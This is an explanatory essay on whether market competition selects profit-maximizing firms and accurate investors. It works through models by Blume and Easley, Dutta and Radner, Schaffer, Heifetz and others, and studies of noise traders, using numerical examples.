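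The wasteful firms, 3 and 4, benefit from making a more balanced mix of goods. Suppose price swings double firm 1's capital in odd years and halve it in even years, and do the reverse to firm 2's. After two years both are back where they started. A small firm that made an even mix of their outputs would multiply its capital by 1.25 every year. Even if it wasted a tenth of its output, its capital would grow by 12.5% a year and be 27% larger after two years. If firms 1 and 2 merged, they could divide capital between the two processes themselves, and firms 3 and 4 would vanish. If firms 1 and 2 stay separate, they may fail even with a large share of the capital. When Blume and Easley started the economy with only the wasteful firms, an entrepreneur who entered with firm 1's technology and a third of all the capital lost everything.

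These reversals require firms with different technologies. If two firms share a technology and one refuses to take certain actions, that firm can at best match the other at any given prices, and it falls behind whenever one of those actions would have been profitable. If the owners are equally patient and these losses are sizable and keep recurring, Blume and Easley's theorem predicts that the restrained firm will disappear, however much prices move. A broadband company that refuses to mislead customers is in this position if it is otherwise identical to its rivals. In the model, it would survive whatever rule it followed if it were the only producer of some good that people want, because the price of that good would rise without limit as the company shrank.

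### Firms that depend on their investors' mistakes

Blume and Easley next let owners make loans and invest in any firm. Only mistaken investors then fund inefficient firms, so these firms last only as long as those investors keep their wealth.

Blume and Easley show that mistaken investors can keep their wealth, and keep inefficient firms alive, indefinitely. To the two-firm economy with ρ = −3 they add a wasteful third firm, which produces 80% as much as firm 2 from the same input. A mistaken investor always puts 87.5% of his savings into firm 1 and the rest into the wasteful firm. A rational investor forecasts the prices that would hold if everybody were rational, so her forecasts are wrong as long as the mistaken investor has any money. She takes over all the wealth only if she starts with more than about 99.94% of it. Otherwise the mistaken investor's share eventually stays between about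 29% and 62%, and the wasteful firm receives roughly 4% to 8% of all investment indefinitely. Blume and Easley chose the rational investor's allocation rule to get this outcome, and with other rules of the same kind she always takes over, so the example does not show that mistaken investors usually keep inefficient firms alive.

In the same paper, an investor whose forecasts are correct no matter what others believe does drive out the mistaken investor. Blume and Easley consider this requirement too demanding, because such an investor would have to understand everyone else's errors and adjust to them exactly.

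Banks can also influence which firms survive. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (Klein, 2007) reports that Nishimura and colleagues found that relatively efficient Japanese firms left the market during the banking crisis of 1996–97 while relatively inefficient ones survived. They concluded that natural selection breaks down in severe recessions. Klein also presents another explanation, that abnormal banking practices favored both the most and the least efficient firms over those in between.

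### How workers' expectations can favor inefficient firms

Pablo Beker extended these results to other markets. In *Are inefficient entrepreneurs driven out of the market?* (2004), he showed that when markets are incomplete, entrepreneurs with inefficient technologies can drive out otherwise similar ones with efficient technologies.

In a later paper, *Retained Earnings Dynamic, Internal Promotions and Walrasian Equilibrium* (Beker 2007), firms grow out of retained earnings and promote junior staff to better-paid skilled jobs. A firm that grows fast promotes more people, so juniors will accept a lower starting wage there. This mechanism does not depend on price swings or investors' mistakes. Suppose promotion is worth $30,000 to a junior worker, and the chance of promotion is 40% at a fast-growing firm and 10% at a slow one. The prospect is worth $12,000 at the first firm and $3,000 at the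 second, so the first can pay $9,000 less. If it pays $18,000 and its rival pays $27,000, it can use 20% more junior workers for the same output and still spend only $21,600 on them for every $27,000 its rival spends.

The firm that workers expect to grow faster has a lower wage bill, so it has more money to reinvest and does grow faster. Workers might equally have expected the other firm to grow faster. Beker constructs a case in which workers are so optimistic about the inefficient firms at the start that almost all workers end up at those firms.

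### Is approximate selection good enough?

Defenders of the survival argument can concede most of this and reply that selection only has to work approximately for economists' purposes. Friedman asked for accurate predictions, not an industry free of mistakes. As Tokumaru notes, Paul Krugman argued in 1996 that maximization and equilibrium are useful fictions that evolutionary biologists also rely on.

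The reply holds up well for industry averages. In the earlier example, entrants keep bringing in a worse rule. If differences in profit turn fully into differences in growth, a rule that lowers the return by two percentage points is followed by 40% of the capital, and the industry's average return is 0.8 points below the maximum. A rule that lowers the return by 20 points is followed by only 11%, and the average is about 2.2 points below. With these rates of entry, the average loss stays under 2.5 points however large the mistake is. An economist who assumes that everyone maximizes profit will therefore predict the average return fairly well, even when a large minority does not.

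Predictions about change are less well supported. Winter's two bakeries behave identically at the old price of bread, so past competition gives no reason to expect both to respond correctly to a new price. Given enough time, the bakery that adjusts its hours will grow at the other's expense, much as mechanized factories do in Alchian's account of higher wages. The defense therefore supports predictions about a permanent tax's effects after twenty years better than predictions about its effects next year.

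Blume and Easley's cycles are a more serious problem because the competitive prediction does not improve with time. But the cycles arise only when consumers hardly substitute one good for the other. At the threshold of ρ = −1.49, doubling the relative price of x reduces the ratio of x to y that people buy by only about a quarter. Two brands of bread, or two broadband contracts in the same city, are much closer substitutes. Investors who foresaw the cycles would also end them by moving their capital early. The instability is therefore mainly a problem for industries that make complementary goods and have little access to outside capital.

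Beker's model with promotions partly supports the defenders. As the theory of perfect competition predicts, profits fall to zero, markets clear and almost all workers in the same job earn the same wage. Yet inefficient firms can hold most of the market, so an economist who used the theory to predict which firms would survive could be wrong.

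## The case that non-maximizers can outlast maximizers

The reversals in Blume and Easley's economy occur only when firms have different technologies or investors have mistaken beliefs. But a firm that does not maximize profit can also outlast a maximizer with the same technology and equally well-informed investors. It may hold more cash than a maximizer would and so avoid bankruptcy for longer. In a market with only a few firms, it may also do better by lowering its rivals' profits.

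### Why a profit maximizer eventually goes bankrupt

The founder in Dutta and Radner's model decides when to pay money out, and a run of losses can bankrupt the firm even if it is profitable on average. Each dollar kept in the firm lowers the risk of bankruptcy, but the owners must wait longer to receive that dollar. The larger the reserve, the less an extra dollar adds to the firm's safety, and at some level of capital the owners gain as much by taking the dollar out. A founder who maximizes the expected present value of payouts therefore pays out nothing until capital reaches that level, then pays out any excess.

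This policy makes bankruptcy certain in the long run. Each time capital reaches the ceiling, there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that losses will use it all up before it gets back there. That chance never shrinks, because the ceiling never rises.

Consider a firm that earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, when the interest rate is 5%. Write a for average earnings, s² for their variance and r for the interest rate. The ceiling is

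b = 2 × ln(λ/θ) / (λ + θ)

where θ and −λ are the two solutions of (s²/2)x² + ax − r = 0. Here it comes to about $84 million. A firm that starts at the ceiling lasts on average

(s²/2a²) × (e^(2ab/s²) − 1) − b/a

years, or about 120. If the standard deviation were $40 million, the founder would keep up to $144 million in the firm, but it would last only about 26 years on average.

A firm that keeps part of its average earnings forever can escape this. If it retains m a year on average and starts with capital y, its chance of never going bankrupt is

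1 − exp(−2my/s²)

Suppose the firm above pays its owners a fixed $5 million a year and retains the other $5 million. If it starts with $84 million in capital, the exponent is 2 × 5 × 84/400 = 2.1, so the firm has an 88% chance of never failing. If it survives the early years, its capital will probably grow too large for any plausible run of losses to exhaust.

The fixed payout provides safety but lowers the present value of payouts from $200 million to $94 million. Other policies cost far less. The table compares four of them, all starting from $84 million. The figures for the rising ceiling are approximate.

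| Payout policy | Present value of payouts | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $84 million (the maximum) | $200 million | Certain to fail, after about 120 years on average |
| Everything above $98 million | $196 million | Certain to fail, after about 255 years on average |
| Everything above a ceiling that starts at $84 million and rises by $1 million a year | $190 million | About an 85% chance of never failing |
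| A fixed $5 million a year | $94 million | An 88% chance of never failing |

So a founder who gives up about 5% of the firm's value can turn certain failure into probable survival.

Dutta and Radner also let the founder choose between safer and riskier projects. Close to bankruptcy, a profit maximizer picks the project with the best ratio of average earnings to variance, just as someone who cared only about the firm's survival would. At the ceiling, the maximizer picks the project with the highest average earnings, however risky it is.

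### How cautious firms find investors

Competition for capital might still eliminate cautious founders, since investors prefer firms that pay out more. In Dutta and Radner's model, this happens only if investors can demand everything the best projects can pay.

Suppose the firm in the table needs $150 million to start, of which it spends $66 million on equipment and legal fees and keeps $84 million as capital. Investors can get payouts with a present value of $1.20 per dollar invested elsewhere, so this firm has to offer them $180 million. If it maximizes profit, it generates $200 million, which leaves $20 million for the founder. With the rising ceiling, it generates $190 million, so the founder can still satisfy the investors and keep $10 million, but nobody would fund the firm with the fixed payout.

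Dutta and Radner's proof works even if the founder's surplus is very small. The founder pays investors what a maximizing firm would have paid them, but leaves the founder's share in the business. When the maximizing firm would have gone bankrupt, this firm may still have the founder's money. From then on it pays out less than its average earnings, so it has a chance of lasting forever. The investors lose nothing compared with their other opportunities.

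The founder's surplus exists because good projects are scarce. If there were enough equally good projects to absorb all the available capital, investors could insist on $200 million for their $150 million, and only maximizers would get funding. Dutta and Radner argue that a delay in copying the best projects is enough to leave some founders with a surplus, and that selection works as Friedman expected only if copying is instant and unlimited. But a short delay leaves only a small surplus, which gives founders little room for caution or other departures from maximizing profit.

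When new firms keep arriving, cautious firms eventually outnumber maximizers, but this can take a very long time. Suppose ten maximizers and ten cautious firms with the rising ceiling start every year. Each maximizer lasts 120 years on average, so their number levels off at about 1,200. About 8.5 of each year's ten cautious firms never fail, so their number keeps growing, but they need more than 1,200 years to become nine tenths of all firms.

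Dutta and Radner count firms and do not measure market share, so a firm that never fails in their model could still lose nearly all of its share. They mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive eventually make up most of the firms, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

### Refinancing and the cost of idle cash

Bankruptcy ends the firm in this model only because raising new money is expensive. The firm in the table would be worth $200 million again if someone put $84 million into it. New investors would therefore gain $116 million, minus the cost of arranging the deal. They would let the firm close only if that cost were enormous or if selling its assets brought in more. If refinancing were cheap, the maximizer could run out of money every century or so and stay in business.

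Dutta and Radner reply that refinancing may become more expensive with each crisis until investors give up. They add that investors often cannot tell bad luck from bad management, so they may decide in advance to replace any founder whose losses get too large. The second argument is more realistic, but it predicts that the founder will be replaced, and the business may continue under someone else. The result therefore applies best to small and young firms, which outsiders find hard to assess.

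The argument also depends on decreasing returns. If every dollar kept in the firm earned more than the interest rate, however large the firm became, a maximizer would never pay anything out. That is why the simple retained-earnings model, where the return on capital is the same at any size, has no ceiling. A return exactly equal to the interest rate would also remove the ceiling, because the owners would lose nothing by holding a larger reserve. Caution conflicts with profit only when spare cash earns less inside the firm than its owners could earn on it elsewhere.

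Whether maximizers are more likely to survive also depends on how profit is defined. A founder who maximized the present value of earnings rather than payouts would never pay anything out and would have the best chance of avoiding bankruptcy. Dutta and Radner reject that definition because investors would never see a return. They note that Nelson and Winter equate profit with earnings, and that selection in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model would favor maximizers.

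People seem inclined to keep too much cash. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) gave laboratory subjects a cash reserve that fluctuated at random and let them decide when to withdraw from it. When the most profitable policy also made survival likely, subjects moved decisively toward it. When profit and survival conflicted sharply, they kept hoarding cash, which lowered their earnings. Ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the hoarding, because Oprea shows in a supplement to the article that it made subjects' total earnings more variable than the optimal policy would have. If business owners behave the same way, many real firms already hold the larger reserves that help a firm last in Dutta and Radner's model.

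### Gaining by hurting rivals

The firms in Dutta and Radner's model do not affect each other's sales. Where a few large firms share a market, each one's decisions change the others' profits, which gives a non-maximizer another way to outlast them. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this spiteful behavior. A firm gives up some profit, which makes its own survival less likely, but it hurts its profit-maximizing rivals more than itself and so is more likely to survive than they are.

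The standard model for such cases is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. Suppose two firms, A and B, each make a profit per unit equal to 12 minus their total output. To maximize its profit, a firm sells half the difference between 12 and its rival's output. If both firms do this, each sells 4 units and earns a profit of 16.

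| A sells | B sells | Profit per unit | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A raises its sales to 6 while B stays at 4, A's profit falls by 4 and B's falls by 8. If each firm also has fixed costs of 10, both made money before the change, but afterwards A makes 2 while B loses 2 and will eventually run out of cash. B cannot save itself by cutting its sales to 3, because it would then earn only 9 before fixed costs.

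In this version A's behavior may not be spiteful. Once B has gone, A can sell 6 units at a profit of 6 each and earn 36 before fixed costs. An owner who expected this would accept the earlier loss as an investment, so A could be maximizing the present value of its payouts. The behavior departs from profit maximization only if A never recovers what it gave up, for example because a new firm replaces B.

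When A sells 6, B cannot earn more than A. A's profit minus B's profit equals the profit per unit times the difference in their sales, which in this case is (6 − B's sales)² and so is never negative. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, call such a strategy unbeatable and trace the idea to Émile Borel, whose example of Parisians tossing coins appears in Alchian's article. Their own example is a company that owns two plants and offers a bonus to the manager whose plant earns more. Both managers choose to sell 6, so the company earns nothing.

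When the two firms sell different products, spite does less damage. If each firm's price in the example fell by 50 cents, instead of a dollar, for every unit the other sells, the unbeatable strategy would still be to sell 6 units. Each firm would earn 18 if both followed it, and about 23 if both maximized profit. If neither firm's sales affect the other's price, the unbeatable strategy is also the most profitable one.

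Real companies sometimes gain from hurting others. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures*, studied firms that pay their chief executives based on how the firm's shares perform relative to those of similar companies. These firms routinely publish information that lowers those companies' share prices, and seem to target the companies whose decline would benefit the executive most. The share prices do not recover, which suggests the information is genuine. The study shows that people respond to rewards for relative success, but not that the firms sacrifice profit or that their rivals fail.

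Spite also has less effect on growth than the profits in the table suggest. A and B have the same unit costs, so they earn the same amount on every unit they sell. If each unit requires the same capital, they also earn the same return on capital. If both grow by reinvesting their profits, they would then expand at the same rate, and A would keep its larger market share without increasing it. A's higher total profit helps it outlast B mainly when both have similar fixed costs or need similar cash reserves.

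### Commitment and managers' pay

In the third row of the table, A earns more than it would if both firms maximized profit. B knows that A will sell 6 units whatever happens, so it does best by selling 3. The price recovers somewhat and A earns 18. But with B selling 3, A could earn 20.25 by cutting its own sales to 4.5. If B expected that cut, it would not limit itself to 3. A therefore gains only if it can commit to selling more than seems profitable at the time.

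John Vickers and Chaim Fershtman each proposed in 1985 that owners can do this by hiring a manager with different goals. Suppose each unit costs 12 to make, and A's owners base their manager's pay three quarters on profit and one quarter on revenue. The manager then counts only 9 of the 12 as a cost and chooses to sell 6 units when B sells 3, which gives the owners as much profit as possible even though the manager isn't trying to maximize it.

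B's owners can do the same. If both pairs of owners set their managers' pay this way, each manager ends up ignoring a fifth of the unit cost. The two firms each sell 4.8 units and earn 11.5, less than the 16 they would earn if nobody delegated. Neither pair can safely stop, because a firm with a profit-maximizing manager would lose out to a rival with an aggressive one. Competition therefore preserves behavior that lowers both firms' profits.

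When firms compete on price, owners instead want managers who are less eager to cut prices. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, find that owners of firms with differentiated products therefore reward managers for less than the full profit on each extra sale, and rivals respond by keeping their own prices high too. Sklivas (1987) likewise finds that delegation makes quantity competition more like perfect competition and price competition more like collusion.

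Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that these are cases of a much more general result. In almost every game in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, some distortion of a player's goal raises that player's actual payoff if the others can see the distortion. This is because a small departure from the best action directly lowers the player's payoff very little, but can have a much larger effect on other players' behavior. If A commits to selling 4.1 units and B stays at 4, A earns 15.99, a loss of only 0.01. But B will cut back to 3.95, which raises A's profit to about 16.2.

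Selection by profit therefore does not lead to a population of profit maximizers in such games. In one example, Heifetz and colleagues let firms overestimate what they earn on each unit, and firms with higher actual profits become more common. With the figures above, the overconfidence that persists approaches 2.4 per unit as the two products become nearly identical. This equals the fifth of the unit cost that the hired managers ignore. Selection among overconfident founders can thus produce the same behavior as deliberate planning by owners.

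### Many rivals and secret commitments

These effects weaken as the number of firms grows. With n identical firms and a unit cost of 12, the managers in the delegation example ignore a fraction (n − 1)/(n² + 1) of the cost. That is 20% with two firms, 9% with ten and 1% with a hundred. In a market of a hundred firms, the profit on each unit is only about 0.12 even if no firm delegates, so a firm would gain little by getting its rivals to cede sales to it. If it committed to selling 50% more, its profit would rise by less than 0.01, compared with 2 for firm A.

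Spite also becomes hard to distinguish from profit maximization as the number of firms grows. With two firms, the unbeatable output is 6 and a maximizer sells 4, but with a hundred firms the two outputs are 0.120 and 0.119.

A commitment that rivals can't see does not change what they do. If B does not know how A pays its manager and keeps selling 4 units, A earns 12 by selling 6, less than the 16 it could earn by maximizing profit. Michael Katz made this point about managers' contracts in 1991. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models in which profit maximization is stable under selection when rivals cannot observe preferences at all. They also show in an example that distorted goals can persist when rivals observe them with some error, so partial secrecy may not be enough for competition to eliminate firms with such goals.

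In 2006 and 2007, a change in American law required public companies to start publishing detailed accounts of how they pay their top executives. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, used the change as a test in industries where an aggressive move by one firm leads others to hold back, as in the Cournot example. About 10% of firms in these industries adopted revenue-based pay for their chief executive for the first time in the first year of the rule. The figure was more than 15% among firms with market shares above the median and less than 7% among the others. This pattern did not appear in industries where firms respond to aggression with aggression.

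Rivals reacted as the theory predicts. After the rule took effect, an increase of one standard deviation in rivals' use of revenue-based pay was associated with a 2.6% fall in a firm's production costs. Bloomfield found no evidence of a connection before the rule. The published version of the study, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), also reports lower profit margins after the change, much as profits fall in the example when both owners delegate.

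This is good evidence that some large firms use pay as a commitment, although industries are hard to sort by type of competition and the result for production is only a correlation. It has little bearing on survival, since Bloomfield did not study whether firms with revenue-based pay outlast the rest.

### When these advantages help an ethical firm

Dutta and Radner's survivors last because they are cautious and reinvest, and firm A gains because its rival expects it to be aggressive. Giving up profit does not by itself help a firm in any of these models, so an ethical limit improves a firm's prospects only if it brings one of these advantages.

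On its own, a costly ethical limit makes bankruptcy more likely. Suppose the firm with the fixed payout of $5 million refuses to mislead its customers, and this lowers its average earnings from $10 million to $8 million. It now retains $3 million a year, and its chance of never failing drops from 88% to 72%. If the owners accept a payout of $3 million, the chance returns to 88% because the firm again retains $5 million a year. An unscrupulous firm that paid its owners the same $3 million would retain more and be even less likely to fail.

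Even so, the honest firm with a 72% chance of surviving has much better long-run prospects than a maximizer, which is certain to fail. If principled founders also tend to want their companies to last, many ethical firms could outlive more profitable ones. This patience also matters among investors.

An ethical limit can also reduce a firm's risk directly. Misleading customers may bring in steady extra income for years and then a large fine. If honesty costs $2 million a year but lowers the standard deviation of earnings from $20 million to $15 million, the firm with the $5 million payout has an 89% chance of never failing, slightly more than without the limit. A limit that costs a little money every day without removing any large risks does not improve the firm's chance of survival.

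Market power usually works against ethical restraint when firms compete on quantity. Suppose A turns away customers whom it could win only by deceiving them, and so sells 3 units in place of 4. If B knows this, it expands to 4.5. A then earns 13.5 and B earns 20.25, compared with 16 each before. Publicity makes matters worse for A, which would have earned 15 if B had not known about the policy and had stayed at 4. (Customers, workers or suppliers who value honesty might reward A for the publicity, but that is a separate advantage.)

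Some ethical aims lead a firm to sell more. A broadband company whose founders want to connect as many households as possible, including poor ones, may keep expanding after a profit maximizer would stop. If its rivals expect this, they expand less. Its principles could therefore raise its profit to 18, where a maximizer in its place would earn 16. The advantage would be small in a market with a hundred competitors.

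When firms compete on price, restraint can raise a firm's profit and still leave it earning less than its rival. Suppose two companies have no costs, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Each charges 4 and earns 32. One of them then promises never to lure customers with misleading introductory offers, which raises its average price to 4.40. The other responds by charging 4.10. The company that made the promise now earns 32.12, slightly more than before, but its rival earns 33.62. If both reinvest their profits, the rival has more money to expand with.

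## Whether investors with mistaken beliefs lose their money

A company that earns less than its rivals can still grow as fast as they do if its owners add their own money. Suppose a family owns a broadband company that refuses to mislead customers and earns 4% on its capital, while its competitors earn 6%. The family also owns farmland and puts part of the rent into new cables every year. The company can keep pace with its competitors until the family runs short of money, so its market share depends on the family's wealth.

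Investors might fund such a company because they wrongly believe that it is more profitable than its rivals, or because they accept that it is less profitable. Economists have mostly studied mistaken investors, like the one who kept a wasteful firm in business in Blume and Easley's example. Many expected these investors to lose their money. Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators can drive prices away from what assets are worth only by buying high and selling low on average, and so losing money. Paul Cootner argued similarly in 1964 that people who forecast stock prices better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would increasingly influence the market price (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*).

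### Earning more by taking more risk

Noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed that noise traders can earn more on average than rational investors. In their model, a bond and a stock pay the same fixed dividend forever. The bond always costs 1, and so would the stock if everyone understood it. But noise traders misjudge the stock's next price by an amount that varies randomly from one generation to the next. Each generation buys when young and sells to the next one when old, so a rational investor who finds the stock cheap still risks having to sell it to an even more pessimistic generation. Rational investors therefore buy less of it, which lowers the price and raises the average return for whoever owns the stock.

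Noise traders who are optimistic on average own more of the stock and collect more of that return. Let e be their average overestimate of the next price and v the variance of their errors. Let n be the proportion of investors who are noise traders, c a measure of how much everyone dislikes risk, and r the bond's return over a generation. The average noise trader then earns more than a rational investor by

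e − (1 + r)² × (e² + v) / (2 × c × n × v)

The first e is the gain from owning more stock. The e² appears because optimism also raises the price, which lowers the return. The v in the numerator reflects bad timing, since noise traders buy most when other noise traders are buying. The v in the denominator helps noise traders, because their unpredictable moods deter rational investors. If r is 100%, n is one half, v is 0.04 and c is 60, noise traders earn more than rational investors when their average overestimate of the price is between 0.08 and 0.52.

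De Long and colleagues warned that a higher average return does not prove that noise traders survive, because they might still be poor "virtually for certain." Suppose an asset gains 70% or loses 50% each year, with equal chances. Its average return is 10% a year, so after 20 years, investors who put everything into it end up with an average of 6.7 times their original stake, but a few very lucky ones account for that high average. An investor who has ten good years and ten bad ones is left with only 20% of the stake, and about three quarters of investors end up with less than they started with.

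The model assumes a fixed proportion of noise traders in each generation, so it cannot show whether their share would grow or shrink. De Long and colleagues therefore also let a few new investors in each generation copy whichever strategy recently earned more. If noise traders are numerous enough to deter rational investors, they earn more and eventually take over; otherwise their share shrinks. With the figures above and an average overestimate of 0.3, the threshold is 36% of investors. If new investors consider risk as well as returns, noise traders always lose influence.

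### The portfolio that grows fastest

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models the wealth of noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are and have no effect on prices. In the model, these traders take too much risk and spend more than rational investors do, yet the probability that they eventually hold a large share of all wealth is close to one.

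The asset that gains 70% or loses 50% shows how a mistake can help an investor. The investors in the table spend nothing and keep the rest of their wealth in cash, which earns no return. Typical growth is the yearly rate over a long period with as many gains as losses.

| Investor | Share of wealth in the asset | Typical growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious, knows the odds | 9% | 0.8% |
| Equally cautious, thinks the chance of a gain is 60% | 21% | 1.3% |
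| Less cautious, knows the odds | 29% | 1.4% |
| Bold, knows the odds | 57% | 0% |
| Puts everything in | 100% | −7.8% |

(The cautious investors have a relative risk aversion of 3, the less cautious one of 1 and the bold one of 0.5. Relative risk aversion is the standard measure of how much people dislike risking a given fraction of their wealth.)

The cautious investor who overestimates the chance of a gain invests more, so their wealth grows faster than that of an equally cautious investor who knows the odds. Underestimating the chance can help a bold investor. Someone with a risk aversion of 0.5 who puts the chance of a gain at 46% would invest exactly 29% of their wealth, the share that makes it grow fastest.

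Blume and Easley showed in a 1992 article, which their survey summarizes, that selection favors the investor whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate, where growth means the change in the share's logarithm. If one investor always leads by this measure, that person ends up with all the wealth, and prices come to reflect that person's beliefs alone. In a market for claims on future events, an investor can achieve the highest expected growth rate by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing the money among the claims according to their true probabilities. Rational investors often have good reasons to do something else, and they may then lose out to people who follow a rule that no rational person would choose.

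Blume and Easley raise two objections to the 1991 result. The first is that the model takes prices as given, so the noise traders never really trade with the rational investors. If noise traders owned most of the wealth, prices would reflect their errors and better-informed investors could profit by betting against them.

Blume and Easley's second objection is to De Long and colleagues' argument that, although any particular noise trader would probably fall behind, a lucky few would grow rich enough to raise the whole group's share. This is true only of an infinitely large group. Suppose 1,000 investors each put everything into a separate asset that is equally likely to gain 70% or lose 50% each year. Their combined wealth may do well for some decades, but after 1,000 years the chance that even one of them still has as much as at the start is about 1%. With infinitely many investors, average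 wealth would grow by 10% a year forever. Since real groups are finite, Blume and Easley conclude that the noise traders' combined share also goes to zero.

### Betting on a coin

If people bet against each other and prices adjust, the more accurate investor has a clear advantage. Suppose two traders regularly bet on a fair coin. One knows it is fair, and the other believes it lands heads 60% of the time. Both have logarithmic utility, which means a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to them however rich they are. Such traders split their stakes according to the probabilities they believe in, so the mistaken trader puts 60% on heads and the accurate one 50%.

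Both traders pay the same prices, so prices cancel out of the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's. Heads multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One head and one tail together multiply it by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a loss of about 2% per toss, so the ratio typically halves in 34 tosses.

Relative entropy gives this rate of loss for any mistake. For each possible event, take the logarithm of its true probability divided by the probability the trader believes in. Then average these logarithms, weighting each by the true probability:

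0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

Relative entropy is zero for a trader whose beliefs are correct and positive for everyone else. It rises roughly with the square of the error, so small mistakes cost a trader very little money.

| Believed chance of heads | Relative entropy | Tosses until relative wealth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | about 3,500 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 138 |
| 60% | 0.0204 | 34 |
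| 75% | 0.144 | 5 |

Luck can hide these losses for a long time. If the traders start with equal wealth, the one who believes the probability is 60% still has about a 30% chance of being ahead after 34 tosses. After 400 tosses, that chance is about 2%.

The price of a bet on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it moves toward 50 cents on the dollar as the accurate trader grows richer. Wealth shifts between the traders exactly as a statistician using Bayes' rule would shift confidence between two theories of the coin.

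### When accuracy decides who survives

In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved that accurate beliefs win in a much more general setting, and Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006. They assume complete markets, so investors can bet on anything they disagree about. They also assume that the economy's total income stays between fixed limits. Whether an investor survives then depends on a survival index:

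survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy

The discount factor measures patience, as in Blume and Easley's theorem about retained earnings. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing left to spend. If all investors are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive.

Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index. Blume and Easley explain this by considering the infinite sequence of tosses. Someone who is certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time believes that a sequence with half heads in the long run is impossible. That person will give up all income in such sequences in exchange for more income in sequences with 60% heads. A cautious trader makes these trades less aggressively and so loses income more slowly, but the income still runs out because the coin is fair.

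A trader with mistaken beliefs can still outlast an accurate one by saving more. A trader with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5% of wealth per toss and bets the rest. Suppose the accurate trader has this discount factor, while the mistaken trader has one of 0.98 and spends only 2%. With each toss, the extra saving adds ln(0.98/0.95), or about 3.1%, to the mistaken trader's relative wealth, and the bad bets take away 2.0%. Relative wealth therefore grows by about 1.1% per toss and doubles in 65 tosses. The mistaken trader eventually owns nearly everything, and the price of a bet on heads settles near 60 cents. The mistaken trader would break even with a discount factor just under 0.97.

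Investors can also learn. Suppose a trader starts out regarding every possible probability of heads as equally likely and updates after each toss. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, this trader's wealth relative to that of someone who always knew the coin was fair has fallen to about an eighth of its starting level. The trader who stubbornly believes in 60% has done about equally badly. After 10,000 tosses, again half of them heads, the learner still has about one eightieth of the original relative wealth, while the stubborn trader has practically nothing. Blume and Easley note that even among learners who all arrive at the truth, some can drive out others, because those with more unknowns to estimate learn more slowly.

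In a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba, where informed traders pay for their information, uninformed traders do not disappear.

Economic growth can change the result. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer later, and those who most want steady spending spend more now. In standard utility functions, relative risk aversion also measures this desire for steady spending. According to Blume and Easley's formula, an investor whose relative risk aversion is lower by one gains an advantage equal to the economy's growth rate. If the economy grows by 3% per toss, a trader with a risk aversion of 1 who believes the chance of heads is 60% will therefore outlast an equally patient trader with accurate beliefs and a risk aversion of 2.

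If all investors have the same preferences, economic growth alone does not keep those with mistaken beliefs from losing their money. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that they still lose it as long as relative risk aversion stays within fixed limits. But *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs take over the market.

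### Bets that nobody can make

An accurate investor profits from other people's mistakes only if there is a way to bet against them. Blume and Easley describe an economy with a single asset, which doubles an investor's money each period. One investor knows this, and the other is convinced that it triples. They are equally patient and start with equal wealth. Their preferences lead them to save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate investor saves 25% of wealth and the optimist 37.5%.

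Both earn the same return, but the optimist reinvests one and a half times as much. The accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 40% after one period and to less than 3% after nine. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, since the optimist never notices that the asset only doubles. The optimist's advantage comes entirely from saving more. If the two could also bet on whether the asset would double or triple, the accurate investor would soon win the optimist's money.

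A model by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, in which the only assets are money and one risky security, gives a less contrived reason for doubt. According to the survey, a patient investor with correct beliefs can disappear from the market. Some investor typically disappears, but beliefs do not determine which one.

### Prices after the money is gone

Mistaken investors can still affect prices after losing most of their wealth. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with a stock that will pay a single dividend between 0 and 1, with larger dividends more likely, and a bond that pays exactly 1. If every investor is rational and has logarithmic utility, the stock costs half as much as the bond.

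A noise trader now enters the market, wanting to own 99.9% of everything in the economy if the dividend turns out to be below 0.001, and just under 0.001 units otherwise. The chance of such a low dividend is one in a million, and the purchase costs only about 0.3% of all wealth, yet the stock falls to a quarter of the bond's price. The other investors would be left with almost nothing in that disaster, so they now pay a great deal for assets that would pay off in it, such as the bond, and much less for the stock, which would pay very little.

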